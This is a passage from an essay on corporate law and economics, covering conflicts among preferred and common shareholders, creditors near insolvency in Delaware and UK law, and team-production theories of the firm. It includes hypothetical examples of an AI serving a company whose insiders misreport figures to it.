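Shareholders in the same company can also disagree because they own different kinds of shares. Preferred shares carry contractual rights that common shares lack, often including a right to be paid first if someone buys the company.

Trados made translation software. From 2000 it raised money from venture capital funds, which received preferred shares and seats on the board. Its revenue rose from $11.3 million in 1999 to $24.8 million in 2003, but the funds had hoped for more. One of their directors told his partners that the investment would "return capital at best". In July 2005 a competitor called SDL bought Trados for $60 million. Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, set out who received what:

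| | If there had been no bonus plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' bonus plan | nothing | $7.8 million |
| Preferred shareholders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Common shareholders | $2.1 million | nothing |
| **Total** | $60 million | $60 million |

At that price, the preferred shareholders had reason to sell, while the common shareholders had reason to wait. Ignoring the bonuses, if Trados had stayed independent and lost $20 million of its value, the preferred shareholders would have borne nearly all of the loss. If it had gained $20 million, they would have had to share the gain with the common shareholders. The common shareholders had only $2.1 million to lose, so they might reasonably have wanted to take the chance.

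The board had adopted the bonus plan to reward managers for a sale, even one that left the common shareholders with nothing. The plan reduced the preferred shareholders' proceeds by about a tenth and the common shareholders' proceeds to zero. Joseph Campbell, the chief executive, received $2.34 million from it, and his total benefits from the sale were nearly ten times what he would have earned in a year running Trados. Jochen Hummel, a founder and director, complained about the conditions attached to his bonus. His share of the plan then rose from 12% to 14%, or about $1.1 million, and two days later the finance chief described him as "obviously a lock" to vote for the sale.

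Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest. He held that when a board has a choice, its duty to the residual claimants generally requires it to put the common shareholders' interests ahead of the preferred shareholders' special rights, which are contractual like a creditor's. The Trados directors had not approached the sale this way. According to *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, Laster found that there was "never any effort to explore prices above $60 million".

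The directors still won, because Laster concluded that the common shares were worth nothing before the sale and their owners therefore lost nothing by it. Unpaid dividends of 8% a year kept adding to what Trados owed the preferred shareholders, and he did not think the company could grow fast enough under its business plan to outpace them. An AI instructed to serve "the shareholders" of Trados would have had to choose between the preferred and the common shareholders. If its instructions had specified the common shareholders, it would still have needed a forecast of the company's growth, and Campbell and Hummel were the people best placed to supply one.

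Some scholars would avoid the conflict by having directors maximise the combined value of the common and preferred shares. Laster rejected this because he saw no principled reason to count the contractual rights of preferred shareholders but not those of creditors, employees and customers. He also thought directors would have to value so many claims at once that holding them to account would become hard. Jensen could answer part of the first objection, since he wanted to count all financial claims, though he would still leave out the machinists. The second objection is convincing while a company is running but much weaker when it is sold, because SDL's offer put a price on the whole of Trados, and the hard question was what the common shares alone might one day be worth.

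### Shareholders who want more than money

Friedman told executives to follow the owners' wishes, which he assumed were mostly about money. Hart and Zingales accept that directors should serve shareholders, but point out that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company she partly owns to do the same.

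Friedman would reply that the company should earn the money and let the shareholder spend it on the causes she chooses. Hart and Zingales agree when the cause is charity, because she can donate as easily as the company can. They disagree when the company earns its profit by doing damage, because she may not be able to undo it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings might achieve more by getting Walmart to stop selling the magazines than by giving her share of the profit to gun-control campaigns.

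Their model fits the choice between SAFE and KEEP THE PLANT, although they wrote it about pollution. SAFE pays the shareholders 40 but costs the machinists 15 in rents compared with KEEP THE PLANT, which pays the shareholders 35. Let *λ* be the weight that a shareholder gives to other people's losses, from 0 for someone who ignores them to 1 for someone who counts them in full. She will vote to keep the plant if

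35 > 40 − 15*λ*,

which means that *λ* must be above one third. The size of her holding makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally. Nor could the shareholders easily choose SAFE and put things right afterwards. If they gave the machinists the whole of their extra 5, the machinists would still be 10 worse off. If the machinists stood to lose only 5, the shareholders could make good the whole loss themselves. *λ* would then have to be above 1, so nobody would vote to keep the plant. Charity works like this in the model, which is why Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about it.

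Share prices do not reveal these values. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so an investor who would vote against pollution will still pay full price for shares in a polluting company. They therefore propose that shareholders vote on corporate policy. They admit that telling boards to consider ethics might let executives disguise their own interests as moral concerns. A vote partly addresses this problem by taking the choice of *λ* away from Calder. If the owners of most of the shares voted to keep the plant, the AI could also infer that they gave the machinists' losses a weight of more than one third, and apply that weight to similar decisions between votes.

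Calder could still influence the result through the figures her office reports. If it reported the machinists' loss as 6 instead of 15, a shareholder would need a *λ* above five sixths to vote for the plant. The outcome also depends on who has the votes. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of the votes, because his special shares carried ten votes each. At Meta's 2022 meeting, the board opposed four shareholder proposals about social harms of the kind McRitchie described. Any vote at Meta would mainly reflect Zuckerberg's *λ*. The result would also be only advisory unless the company's charter made it binding.

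### Today's shareholders and tomorrow's

In March 1989 Time, which published magazines and owned the television channel HBO, agreed to merge with Warner, a film and music company, by exchanging shares. On June 7 a rival film company, Paramount, offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash. The next day Time's share price rose from $126 to $170. Time's board rejected the offer and decided instead to buy Warner for cash, starting with 51% of its shares at $70 each. Stock-exchange rules had required Time's shareholders to vote on the original merger because it meant issuing new shares, but the cash purchase needed no vote.

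Paramount and some shareholders sued. In *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let the purchase go ahead. It held that Time had not put itself up for sale, so its board had no duty to get the best immediate price. It also held that a cash offer for every share can threaten a company even if the price is adequate. In a passage Laster quotes in *Trados*, the court said that directors' duties include "the selection of a time frame for achievement of corporate goals", and that directors may not delegate this to the shareholders.

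The ruling leaves one of the five questions about a target, the choice of period, to the board, and a lot of money can depend on that choice. Anyone who had planned to sell that summer stood to lose up to $49 a share if the price fell back to $126. For a shareholder who wanted a return of 10% a year, the board's plan would have matched $175 in cash only if it made the shares worth about $282 in five years, or $454 in ten. A longer period also gave the directors more time before anyone could prove them wrong.

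Time's directors had good commercial reasons for wanting Warner, and had been studying a merger for about two years before Paramount appeared. But they also wanted to preserve what they called the "Time Culture" by keeping Time's people in charge. In the original merger they had agreed to give Warner's shareholders about 22% more Time stock than market prices implied, partly in exchange for control over how the combined company would be run. An outsider would struggle to tell how much of this was for the shareholders of 1999 rather than the executives of 1989. Blair and Stout would be less troubled by the board's freedom, since they don't think shareholders should control directors.

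If "the long run" covers everyone who holds or will hold the shares, a board can justify almost any loss to current shareholders as a benefit to future ones. In *McRitchie*, Laster avoids balancing the two groups by saying that directors strictly owe their duties to the corporation for the benefit of the shares, and that who owns the shares is incidental. The company can normally keep shareholders' capital indefinitely, and the directors' job is to make it grow. They may still sell the company early if that is worth more, as a maker of buggy whips should have done before cars arrived. They may also resist speculators who want a quick profit, as Delaware courts have allowed in several takeover fights.

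This settles many of the disagreements so far, much as Watson does by making the fund the object of the board's duty. A share has no pumps to buy, no rival company, no concern for machinists and no plan to retire next year. But it also has no attitude to risk, and a board needs one to choose between GAMBLE and SAFE. An investment fund with hundreds of holdings might prefer GAMBLE's average of 60 to SAFE's certain 40. Someone who owned only Ferriby would discount GAMBLE for its risk, and would prefer SAFE if the discount were more than a third. Booth thinks directors should imagine an owner who holds only the one company. Unless someone fixes the discount beforehand, Calder can choose one that suits her plan.

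### Share price or estimated value

Even a single shareholder with settled tastes needs a way to tell whether a plan has made the shares more valuable. The obvious measure is their price, which is public and does not come from Calder's office. The alternative is intrinsic value, an estimate of what all the company's future payments to shareholders are worth today. It is closer to what a long-term owner wants, but insiders usually make the estimate.

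Insiders can also affect the price, because investors rely on profits that insiders report. In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) reports that most of them would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing the profit that analysts expected that quarter. The published version reports that 78% admitted sacrificing long-term value to make profits look smoother. They would rather do this by changing what the business did than by using the freedom that accounting rules allow. One of the researchers said in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that this had surprised them.

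People have little reason to confess to this if they don't do it, so the true share may be higher than 78%. But the percentage doesn't measure how much value companies lost, because an executive who put off a minor repair counts the same as one who cancelled a factory. The answers are also more than twenty years old. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) reports a later survey of 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who attributed about half of the quality of reported profits to factors beyond managers' discretion. On that view, managers' choices still strongly influence the number investors watch most closely.

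Suppose that Ferriby's shares trade on an exchange, that it earns $400,000 a year, and that investors value it at ten times its profit, or $4 a share. Calder cancels $20,000 of training that would have saved the company $60,000 later. Profit rises to $420,000, and if investors expect it to stay there, the share price rises to $4.20. Calder could sell her 100,000 shares at once and make an extra $20,000. If she had to keep them for years, she would bear a tenth of the company's $40,000 net loss, or $4,000.

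When executives can sell their shares therefore matters. Companies often pay them in shares or options that vest, meaning the executive gets to keep them only after a set period. A long period gives an executive a reason to care about later results, but an executive who expects to sell soon has a reason to raise this quarter's profit. A takeover can bring the vesting date forward. Laster notes in *McRitchie* that immediate vesting gives directors a good reason to get the highest price from a buyer, but may also distort their judgment about whether to sell the company.

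Share buybacks can raise profit per share, a popular measure of performance, without improving the business. Suppose Ferriby borrows $400,000 at 5% and buys back 100,000 of its million shares at $4. Interest cuts its annual profit from $400,000 to $380,000, but with only 900,000 shares left, profit per share rises from 40 cents to about 42. Each share is still worth $4, because the new debt reduces the total value of the shares by a tenth and there are a tenth fewer of them. If Calder's bonus required 42 cents a share, she would have earned it. Buybacks are also an ordinary way to return spare cash to shareholders, and Meta spent more than $44 billion on its own shares in 2021, so an AI could not treat every buyback as a trick. It could check whether the value of each share had risen along with profit per share.

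Intrinsic value would expose both manoeuvres if the estimates behind it were honest, but an insider can skew those estimates too. Suppose a training school would cost Ferriby 10 today and save it 18 in eight years. If the board discounts future money at 6% a year, that saving is worth 11.3 today and the school is a good investment. At 8% it is worth 9.7 and the school loses money. Finance textbooks would support either rate for a company like Ferriby. The board could stop Calder from picking a rate to fit her plan by setting the rate before seeing any proposals, though the estimate of 18 would still come from her office.

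## Creditors and the firm close to insolvency

The disputes so far were among shareholders. GAMBLE gives them as a group something to gain at the expense of Ferriby's creditors. Compared with SAFE, it lowers the company's total value from 100 to 95 but raises the value of the shares from 40 to 60. (Ferriby's figures are still in units of $100,000.)

Limited liability explains the difference. If the new pump fails, Ferriby will be worth 10 and owe 60. If the shareholders had to pay the missing 50, they would face an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 50. That averages 35, so they would prefer the 40 from SAFE. Because the creditors bear the missing 50 instead, an average loss of 25, the plan raises the shareholders' average payoff even though it lowers the company's average value.

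Economists call this risk-shifting, and shareholders can gain from it even when the company is not in visible trouble. Under SAFE, Ferriby could repay all its creditors and have 40 left over. With the same two plans, shareholders would do better under GAMBLE at any level of debt above 20.

A lender who expects the gamble can charge for it. To receive 60 on average from GAMBLE, Ferriby's creditors would need to be promised 110, since they would collect only 10 if the pump failed. The shareholders would then have 35 on average, 5 less than under SAFE, so they would bear the whole loss themselves. They would do better to promise before borrowing that Ferriby will not stake itself on one product. But a loan agreement can't list every possible gamble, and once the bank has lent on ordinary terms, the shareholders are again tempted to gamble.

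Creditors have the opposite bias. They collect at most 60 however well Ferriby does, so a board that served only them would turn down good risks as well as bad ones.

### A judgment under appeal

A Delaware judge set out both biases in a footnote to a decision about the film studio MGM. Giancarlo Parretti bought MGM in November 1990 for $1.33 billion, of which he and his companies put in at most $107 million. Five months later, unpaid suppliers forced it into bankruptcy court. Its bank lent another $145 million on condition that Alan Ladd, an experienced film producer, ran the company. Parretti still controlled 98.5% of the shares and wanted quick sales of MGM's assets to repay the bank and regain control. When Ladd's team did not sell quickly, Parretti accused it of disloyalty to the main shareholder.

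In *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland, N.V. v. Pathe Communications Corporation*, Allen (1991) rejected the accusation. He held that, at least in "the vicinity of insolvency", a board owes its duty to the corporate enterprise and is not merely the shareholders' agent. In footnote 55, he explains why the distinction matters.

Allen imagined a company whose only asset is a court judgment for $51 million. The losing side can afford to pay but has appealed. The company owes its bondholders $12 million. There is a 25% chance that the appeal court will affirm the judgment, a 70% chance that it will cut it to $4 million, and a 5% chance that it will reverse it and leave the company with nothing. In millions of dollars, the judgment is worth

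0.25 × 51 + 0.70 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 12.75 + 2.80 + 0 = 15.55.

The company is therefore solvent on average, although there is a 75% chance that it will be unable to pay its bondholders in full. Allen considered two offers to settle, one of $12.5 million and one of $17.5 million. The table adds the bondholders' average return and the offer at which each group would change its mind:

| $ million | Let the appeal run | Settle for 12.5 | Settle for 17.5 | Would accept anything above |
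|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | 5.80 | 12 | 12 | 5.80 |
| Shareholders | 9.75 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 21.75 |
| **Firm value** | **15.55** | 12.5 | 17.5 | **15.55** |

The bondholders would accept either offer, $12.5 million or $17.5 million. Shareholders who care only about their average payoff would refuse both, because a 25% chance of $39 million is worth more to them than the certain $5.5 million they would get from the larger offer. The company as a whole should refuse the smaller offer and accept the larger one, a combination neither group would choose for itself.

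In his footnote, Allen first values the shares at $3.55 million, the value of the judgment less the debt, and later at $9.75 million if the appeal goes ahead. The lower figure subtracts the full $12 million owed to the bondholders, as if they were sure to receive it, but on average they would get $5.8 million. The $6.2 million difference is the value of limited liability to these shareholders.

He concluded that directors would reach the right answer only if they could think of the corporation as "a legal and economic entity". In this example the entity's interest is firm value, which is one reading of the entity view. He also named employees among the groups whose wishes might differ from the corporation's interest, but his imaginary company has none, so the arithmetic does not show whether their losses should count.

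### Delaware draws the line at insolvency

Creditors then tried to use Allen's remark to establish a duty owed to them. Clearwire, which planned a national wireless internet service, had agreed to pay a group of educational broadcasters more than $24.3 million for radio licences. The market for the licences collapsed in 2002 and Clearwire ran out of money. One of the broadcasters sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, the company's main backer. It argued that directors owed duties directly to a large creditor when their company was insolvent or in the "zone of insolvency" just short of it.

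The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation, Inc. v. Gheewalla* (Holland, 2007). It said that while a company is solvent, however narrowly, its directors must continue to serve the corporation for the benefit of its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors replace shareholders as "the residual beneficiaries of any increase in value" and may bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. But they may never sue directors for breaching a fiduciary duty owed to creditors. The broadcaster had given up any derivative claim, so it lost.

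Holland's main reason was that creditors are already protected by contracts, security over assets, bankruptcy law and rules against fraudulent transfers. He also thought directors of a failing company must be free to bargain hard with individual creditors, which they could hardly do if each creditor could sue them personally.

Taken literally, the ruling reverses Allen's answer, because his imaginary company is solvent and directors working for its shareholders would refuse the $17.5 million. But Holland also quoted an earlier opinion that lets a board take risks for shareholders if it follows a plausible strategy to maximise the firm's value. He did not explain what a board should do when maximising equity value would not maximise firm value.

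*Quadrant v. Vertin* concerned Athilon, a financial company that was deeply insolvent for several years after the 2008 crisis. Quadrant, a creditor, complained that the board had adopted a high-risk strategy to benefit EBF, an investment firm that had come to own all of Athilon's shares. Laster, the judge in the Dole and *Trados* cases, refused to condemn the strategy. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Clarifies Fiduciary Issues in Insolvent Company Context* (2015), he held that directors of an insolvent company need not close it for the creditors' sake and should still try to "maximize the economic value of the firm". If a plan appears rationally designed to do that, judges will not ask whether it helps some claimants more than others.

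Insolvency in Delaware therefore changes who may sue more than it changes what the board should do, so it matters when a company counts as insolvent. Athilon's directors argued that a creditor should lose the right to sue if the company recovers, or should have to prove that the company had no reasonable prospect of recovering. In May 2015 Laster rejected both arguments. Justia's *Quadrant Structured Prods. Co., Ltd. v. Vertin* (2015) requires the creditor to show that the company was insolvent when the suit began, either because it owed more than it owned or because it could not pay its debts on time. If the directors had won, an owner who also held the company's debt could have ended a creditor's lawsuit by exchanging some of that debt for shares. Laster also wrote that there is "no legally-recognized zone of insolvency" for fiduciary claims, as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Fleshing Out Creditor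 Derivative Standing in Delaware*.

A firm's return to solvency can also prevent creditors from bringing fiduciary claims over what it does afterwards. About six months after Athilon became solvent again, it bought back a large block of its notes from its owner. Potter Anderson's *Quadrant Structured Prods. Co. v. Vertin* records that in October 2015, after a trial, Laster held that Quadrant had no standing to bring fiduciary claims over that purchase.

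### The United Kingdom's sliding scale

British judges chose a gradual change. In May 2009 the directors of a British company, AWA, paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA would have to help clean up pollution in the Fox River in Wisconsin, at an unknown cost. By the directors' best estimate of that cost, AWA was solvent, but Phillips, Arnold and Kok, in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, note that the liability later proved much greater. AWA went into insolvent administration in 2018, and BTI, a company that had taken over AWA's claims, tried to recover the dividend from the directors.

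In *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that British directors must sometimes consider creditors' interests, even when deciding on an otherwise lawful dividend. The majority held that this duty begins when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or bordering on it, or that an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors must then balance creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors more weight as the company's position worsens. Once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors' interests become paramount. The judges held unanimously that the directors in this case had not breached the duty, because in 2009 insolvency was a real risk but not a probable one.

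The directors owe this duty to the company, not to any creditor, so a claim for breach belongs to the company. In the leading case on the duty, *West Mercia Safetywear v Dodd* (1987), the company's liquidator brought the claim, as Phillips and colleagues recount.

A sliding weight leaves much to the judgment of whoever sets it. GAMBLE gives Ferriby's shareholders 20 more than SAFE and its creditors 25 less, so SAFE is the better choice only if a creditor's dollar counts for more than 80% of a shareholder's. The judges gave no percentages. Lord Briggs, who gave the majority judgment, said that much would depend on "what the directors reasonably regard as the degree of likelihood" of a rescue, in a passage quoted by JD Supra. Lady Arden proposed a firmer test, under which directors could try to save the company only if they were satisfied that creditors as a body would do better than in an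 immediate liquidation.

The two systems can treat the same company differently:

| Company | Delaware | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ferriby choosing between SAFE and GAMBLE (worth 100, owes 60) | The board serves shareholders, who alone may sue for the company | The board serves shareholders, unless its plan makes failure probable |
| Allen's company during the appeal (worth 15.55, owes 12, in $ million) | The same | The board probably has to weigh creditors' interests too, because failure is 75% likely |
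| Ferriby after the pump fails (worth 10, owes 60) | The board maximises value for everyone with an interest, and creditors may sue for the company | Creditors' interests come first, and a liquidator may sue for the company |

GAMBLE harms Ferriby's creditors on the day the board chooses it, when the company is comfortably solvent. By the time Delaware law lets them sue, the money is gone, and the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors. British law might protect creditors earlier, once insolvency is probable. If "probable" means more likely than not, GAMBLE's 50% chance of failure is exactly at the threshold, and Calder could keep the creditors out of the decision by reporting a 51% chance of success.

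### An AI that must know whether the company is solvent

Suppose Ferriby tells its AI to serve the shareholders while the company is solvent and the creditors once it isn't. This rule is simpler than the law in either place, but it gives the AI a definite target because the facts determine whose interests count. The problem is that the AI has to rely mostly on insiders to learn whether Ferriby is solvent.

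After a bad year, say, Ferriby still owes 60 but would fetch only 55 in a sale. Calder wants to try one more pump instead. It has a 20% chance of making the company worth 120, and otherwise leaves it worth 20:

| | Sell now | One more pump |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 55 | 28 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 12 |
| **Firm value** | **55** | 40 |

If the AI knows the true figures, it serves the creditors and recommends the sale. If Calder's office instead reports that a sale would bring 61, an exaggeration of about 11%, the AI concludes that Ferriby is solvent and starts to work for the shareholders. They would get 1 from the reported sale and 12 on average from the pump, so it recommends the pump. Because the report overstates the sale by 6, the creditors lose 27 on average and Calder's own shares gain $120,000.

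To raise cash for the MGM purchase, Parretti had the studio license film rights to Reteitalia, an Italian company. A secret letter let Reteitalia return the Italian rights and demand $113 million plus interest. Allen found that Parretti knew of the letter, although Parretti had denied it under oath. Neither the bank nor Ladd's team learned of it until May 1991, after the bank had agreed to its new loan. An AI working from MGM's accounts would have seen only an entry for "advances", with no sign that the company might have to pay $113 million at once.

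An AI that always served firm value would not need the switch. It would recommend selling Ferriby whether it had the true figures or Calder's false ones, since 61 is still more than 40. Calder would have to raise the reported chance of the new pump's success from 20% to more than 35% to change its recommendation. The AI would not need to know how much Ferriby owed, either, because debts determine how lenders and shareholders divide the company's value, not which plan produces more of it, unless bankruptcy itself destroys some. Delaware's courts already describe the task of an insolvent company's board in much the same way.

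But firm value also depends on insiders' estimates, and a small error in them can change which option appears to be worth more, as it could with SAFE and GAMBLE. In Allen's example, $17.5 million is a good offer if the chance of complete victory is 25%. If the company's lawyers put that chance at 30% and the chance of a reduced award at 65%, the judgment appears to be worth $17.9 million and the AI would refuse the offer. Even an honest estimate can be badly wrong, as happened with the Fox River.

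*Sequana* shows another weakness of firm value as a target. A dividend moves money without creating any. If Ferriby chose SAFE and then paid its shareholders 50, they would have 50 instead of 40 and the creditors would have 50 instead of 60. The total would still be 100, so an AI that looked only at the total would have no reason to object. The total also stays the same when a company buys its notes from its owner at too high a price, since the owner gains what everyone else loses. An AI with this target would need a separate rule about payments to insiders, and any rule that protected creditors would again depend on what the company owes and whether it can pay.

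Some of that information is hard for insiders to control. Reteitalia's claim came to light because MGM's auditors wrote to the other side and got an answer, and an AI could ask every lender and major customer to confirm what Ferriby owes them. Unpaid bills are even harder to hide. Parretti had ordered MGM's finance staff to slow payments to suppliers and then cut the accounts-payable departments from 21 people to 8. By January 1991 their manager was reporting about 75 calls a day from suppliers. An AI doing the manager's job would have known that MGM couldn't pay its debts on time, whatever the balance sheet showed. It would have less warning of GAMBLE, because Ferriby could go on paying every bill until the new pump failed.

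## Team production and the board as mediator

Firm value excludes the machinists' rents, and Blair and Stout's theory gives an economic reason to count them. Economists had been working since the 1970s on how to pay people who produce something together, and the theory grew out of that problem.

### Output that nobody can divide

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men loading cargo into a truck. Neither can do the job alone, and even someone watching them would find it very hard to measure what each contributes. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production. They defined it as production that uses several types of resource, not all owned by one person, and whose product is not the sum of separate outputs from each resource.

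The movers could agree beforehand to split their fee equally, but then each could slack and still collect half of whatever they earned. If they waited until the truck was full to decide the split, each would waste time arguing for a larger share.

Blair (2015), in *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, finds both problems in Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. Two brothers, George and Telemachus Demoulas, ran it in the 1950s and 1960s and apparently understood that their families would share its wealth equally. George died young, and none of his children joined the business. Telemachus expanded it for decades, and courts later found that he had moved some of its wealth into companies that only his side of the family owned. In June 2014 the board dismissed his son, Arthur T. Demoulas, as chief executive. Thousands of employees and customers boycotted the stores until the two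 sides reached an agreement in August. Industry specialists put the cost at more than $10 million a day. Blair, who had no inside knowledge of the quarrel, suspects that one side was standing by the equal split while the other wanted credit for its work.

Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was to make one member of the team a monitor, who pays the others what they could earn elsewhere and keeps the rest. The monitor then has a strong reason to catch slackers, and the others have no surplus to argue over. Easterbrook and Fischel's case for putting shareholders first similarly assumes that whoever gets what is left has the best reason to want good decisions.

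The remedy suits interchangeable workers. Alchian and Demsetz compared telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell. A Ferriby machinist, by contrast, has made a firm-specific investment by learning Ferriby's designs. If Calder were the monitor, she would pay the machinists only the outside wage and keep their rents. Machinists who expected this would not have learned the designs.

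### Holmström's theorem

A monitor also can't help if she can't see who is slacking. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered teams whose members can see the total output but not one another's effort. He proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members will get them all to work as hard as would be best for the group.

Suppose a designer, Nell, and a machinist, Omar, leave Ferriby to build pumps together. Their output is the sum of their efforts, and each bears a burden of *e*²/2 for an effort of *e*. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and *e* to the burden, so it is worth making until *e* reaches 1. If they share the output equally, Nell receives only half of what her extra effort adds, so she stops when *e* reaches 1/2, whatever Omar does, and Omar does the same.

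| Arrangement | Nell's effort | Omar's effort | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| Nell keeps everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

Equal shares are the best fixed percentages they could choose, and they still lose a quarter of the possible surplus. (Output here is a simple sum, unlike in Alchian and Demsetz's definition, but the theorem needs only that nobody can see the parts.)

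A cleverer rule with bonuses and fines would not get Nell and Omar to work at the best level either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) proves this even for rules under which pay jumps suddenly. Suppose both are working at the best level and output falls by 0.01. If Nell caused the fall, she saved about 0.01 in effort, so her pay must drop by about 0.01 to deter her. But Omar could have caused the same fall, so his pay must drop by as much. Total pay must therefore fall by about 0.02, although there is only 0.01 less to share out. In a team of thirty, it would have to fall by about 0.30.

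Nell and Omar can avoid this problem if some of the output can go to an outsider, whom economists call a budget breaker. Under Border's scheme, they could each receive 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. Each then gains 0.4 by working fully, after subtracting 0.5 for their effort, and gains nothing by slacking. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.2 if they meet the target and the whole output if they miss it.

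This gives the outsider a reason to want them to fail. If she secretly paid Nell 1 to cut her effort to 0.9, output would be 1.9 and the outsider would keep 0.9 after the bribe, instead of her usual 0.2. Nell would be better off too, and Omar would have worked without pay. As Blair and Stout point out, the budget breaker therefore must have no control over what the team does. The scheme also depends on each partner trusting the other to work. If Nell expects Omar to do nothing, she won't try to reach the target alone, because that would cost her 2 to earn 0.9.

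Repeated dealings can also prevent slacking, according to *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017). Suppose Nell and Omar share equally but each promises full effort on every job. By slacking once, Nell gains 0.125. If both then return to half effort for good, she loses 0.125 on every later job. The promise holds if each job matters to them at least half as much as the one before it. This solution is simple only when slacking is the sole problem, and real teams have others. Professional cyclists, for example, know more about their own fitness than their teammates do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had put its effort into a leader who was unwell on a day when he himself was strong.

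Later work found limits to the theorem. Holmström assumed that team members do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that if they do mind it, a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when output is low, can sometimes produce the best effort while still sharing out everything. *Joint Production in Teams* proves that when output can be measured in several ways, a scheme that achieves both nearly always exists if the total number of choices the members make, divided by one less than the number of members, is smaller than the number of separate measures. Thirty machinists who each chose only how hard to work would need two measures to meet this condition, since 30/29 is just over 1. If each also chose how carefully to work and how much to teach new staff, they would need four.

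The theorem shows that it is hard to design good pay for a team when people can observe only one overall result. Blair and Stout's theory is strongest for work of that kind. The theorem doesn't prove that contracts must fail in every workplace. Ferriby, for example, might find four measures in its test results, delivery times, repair records and training costs.

### When ownership discourages the owner

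Besides effort, a team may need its members to make firm-specific investments, which leave them vulnerable to one another. Economists had usually answered that one party should own the business. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart accepted that this always has a drawback, because any control one side gains is lost by the other. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose work would benefit more from having control than the other side's work would suffer from losing it.

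Suppose Nell and Omar's next pump will bring in $1 million if each first spends $300,000 learning skills that only this pump requires. The surplus would be $400,000. If Nell owns the business and can dismiss Omar at will, she can offer him very little once he has trained. Omar can foresee this, so he won't train.

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales went further in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), arguing that ownership can also weaken the owner's incentive to specialise. Suppose Omar is so hard to replace that he can always bargain for half of the proceeds. If Nell spends 3 on training, she gets 5 and is left with 2. But she could skip the training and sell the business to someone who would run it with Omar alone. The pump would then bring in only 6, of which the buyer would get 3. If the buyer paid Nell 2.5, she would do better than by training. Omar would get 3 for a skill that cost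 him 3, so Nell's power to sell would leave him little reason to train either.

Rajan and Zingales thought that controlling access to critical resources could work better than ownership, because access gives people power only if they make the right investment. A machinist whom Ferriby allows to work on its newest designs gains nothing from that access unless he learns the designs. Rajan and Zingales also gave a reason for making an outsider who takes no part in production the owner. If the outsider received 2% of the proceeds, she would get 0.2 when both partners trained and 0.12 when only Omar did, so she would want both to train. She could exclude anyone who did not train, and if she divided the rest equally, each partner would be left with 1.9.

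The general point was familiar by 2002, when *Theory of firm scope* (Hart and Holmstrom 2002) noted that it is sometimes best to take assets away from people to improve their incentives to invest. But the arrangement works only if the outsider can't take more than her small share. If she could, Nell and Omar would have replaced one owner who might exploit them with another.

### A board above the team

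Holmström, like Rajan and Zingales, saw the role of outsiders in his theory as a reason for shareholders to own companies that other people work in. Blair and Stout disagreed because they counted shareholders as members of the team. Once the company has spent an investor's money on wages and specialised machines, that money is as tied to the company as a machinist's training. One shareholder can sell at a reasonable price, but if all of them tried to sell at once, they would lose much of what they had invested.

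In Blair and Stout's theory, the outsider is the corporation itself. It holds title to the assets and keeps whatever the business earns until the board pays it out. A board of directors exercises control on its behalf, and the directors typically receive a fixed fee and perhaps some shares. Investors, managers and workers all give up control over what they have put in and over the joint output. They accept this because if any of them kept control, the others would be less willing to invest. Even founders can lose the power to run the company. By 1985, Apple's board had taken day-to-day management away from Steve Jobs, who had helped start the company in 1976.

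The corporation is an imperfect budget breaker. Holmström's scheme works because the team never gets back what it forfeits. If Ferriby withheld its profits after a bad year and paid them to the same people later, they would lose little from the delay. Blair and Stout observe that public companies typically keep about half of their profits, but this shows only that the money stays in the company for a while.

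Their stronger argument is that shareholders should want a promise to workers because it encourages workers to invest in skills. Suppose Ferriby's machinists have not yet learned its designs, and that learning them would cost the machinists 12 in all. Once trained, they would earn rents of 25 under KEEP THE PLANT and 10 under SAFE, so they will learn only if they expect the plant to stay. Without their skill, Ferriby would be worth only 85, leaving shareholders 25 after creditors take 60. With it, shareholders would get 35 under KEEP THE PLANT and 40 under SAFE, so they would prefer SAFE once the machinists had trained. If shareholders can insist on SAFE later, the machinists will not train and shareholders will end up with 25. Shareholders can get 35 by handing the decision to a trusted board beforehand.

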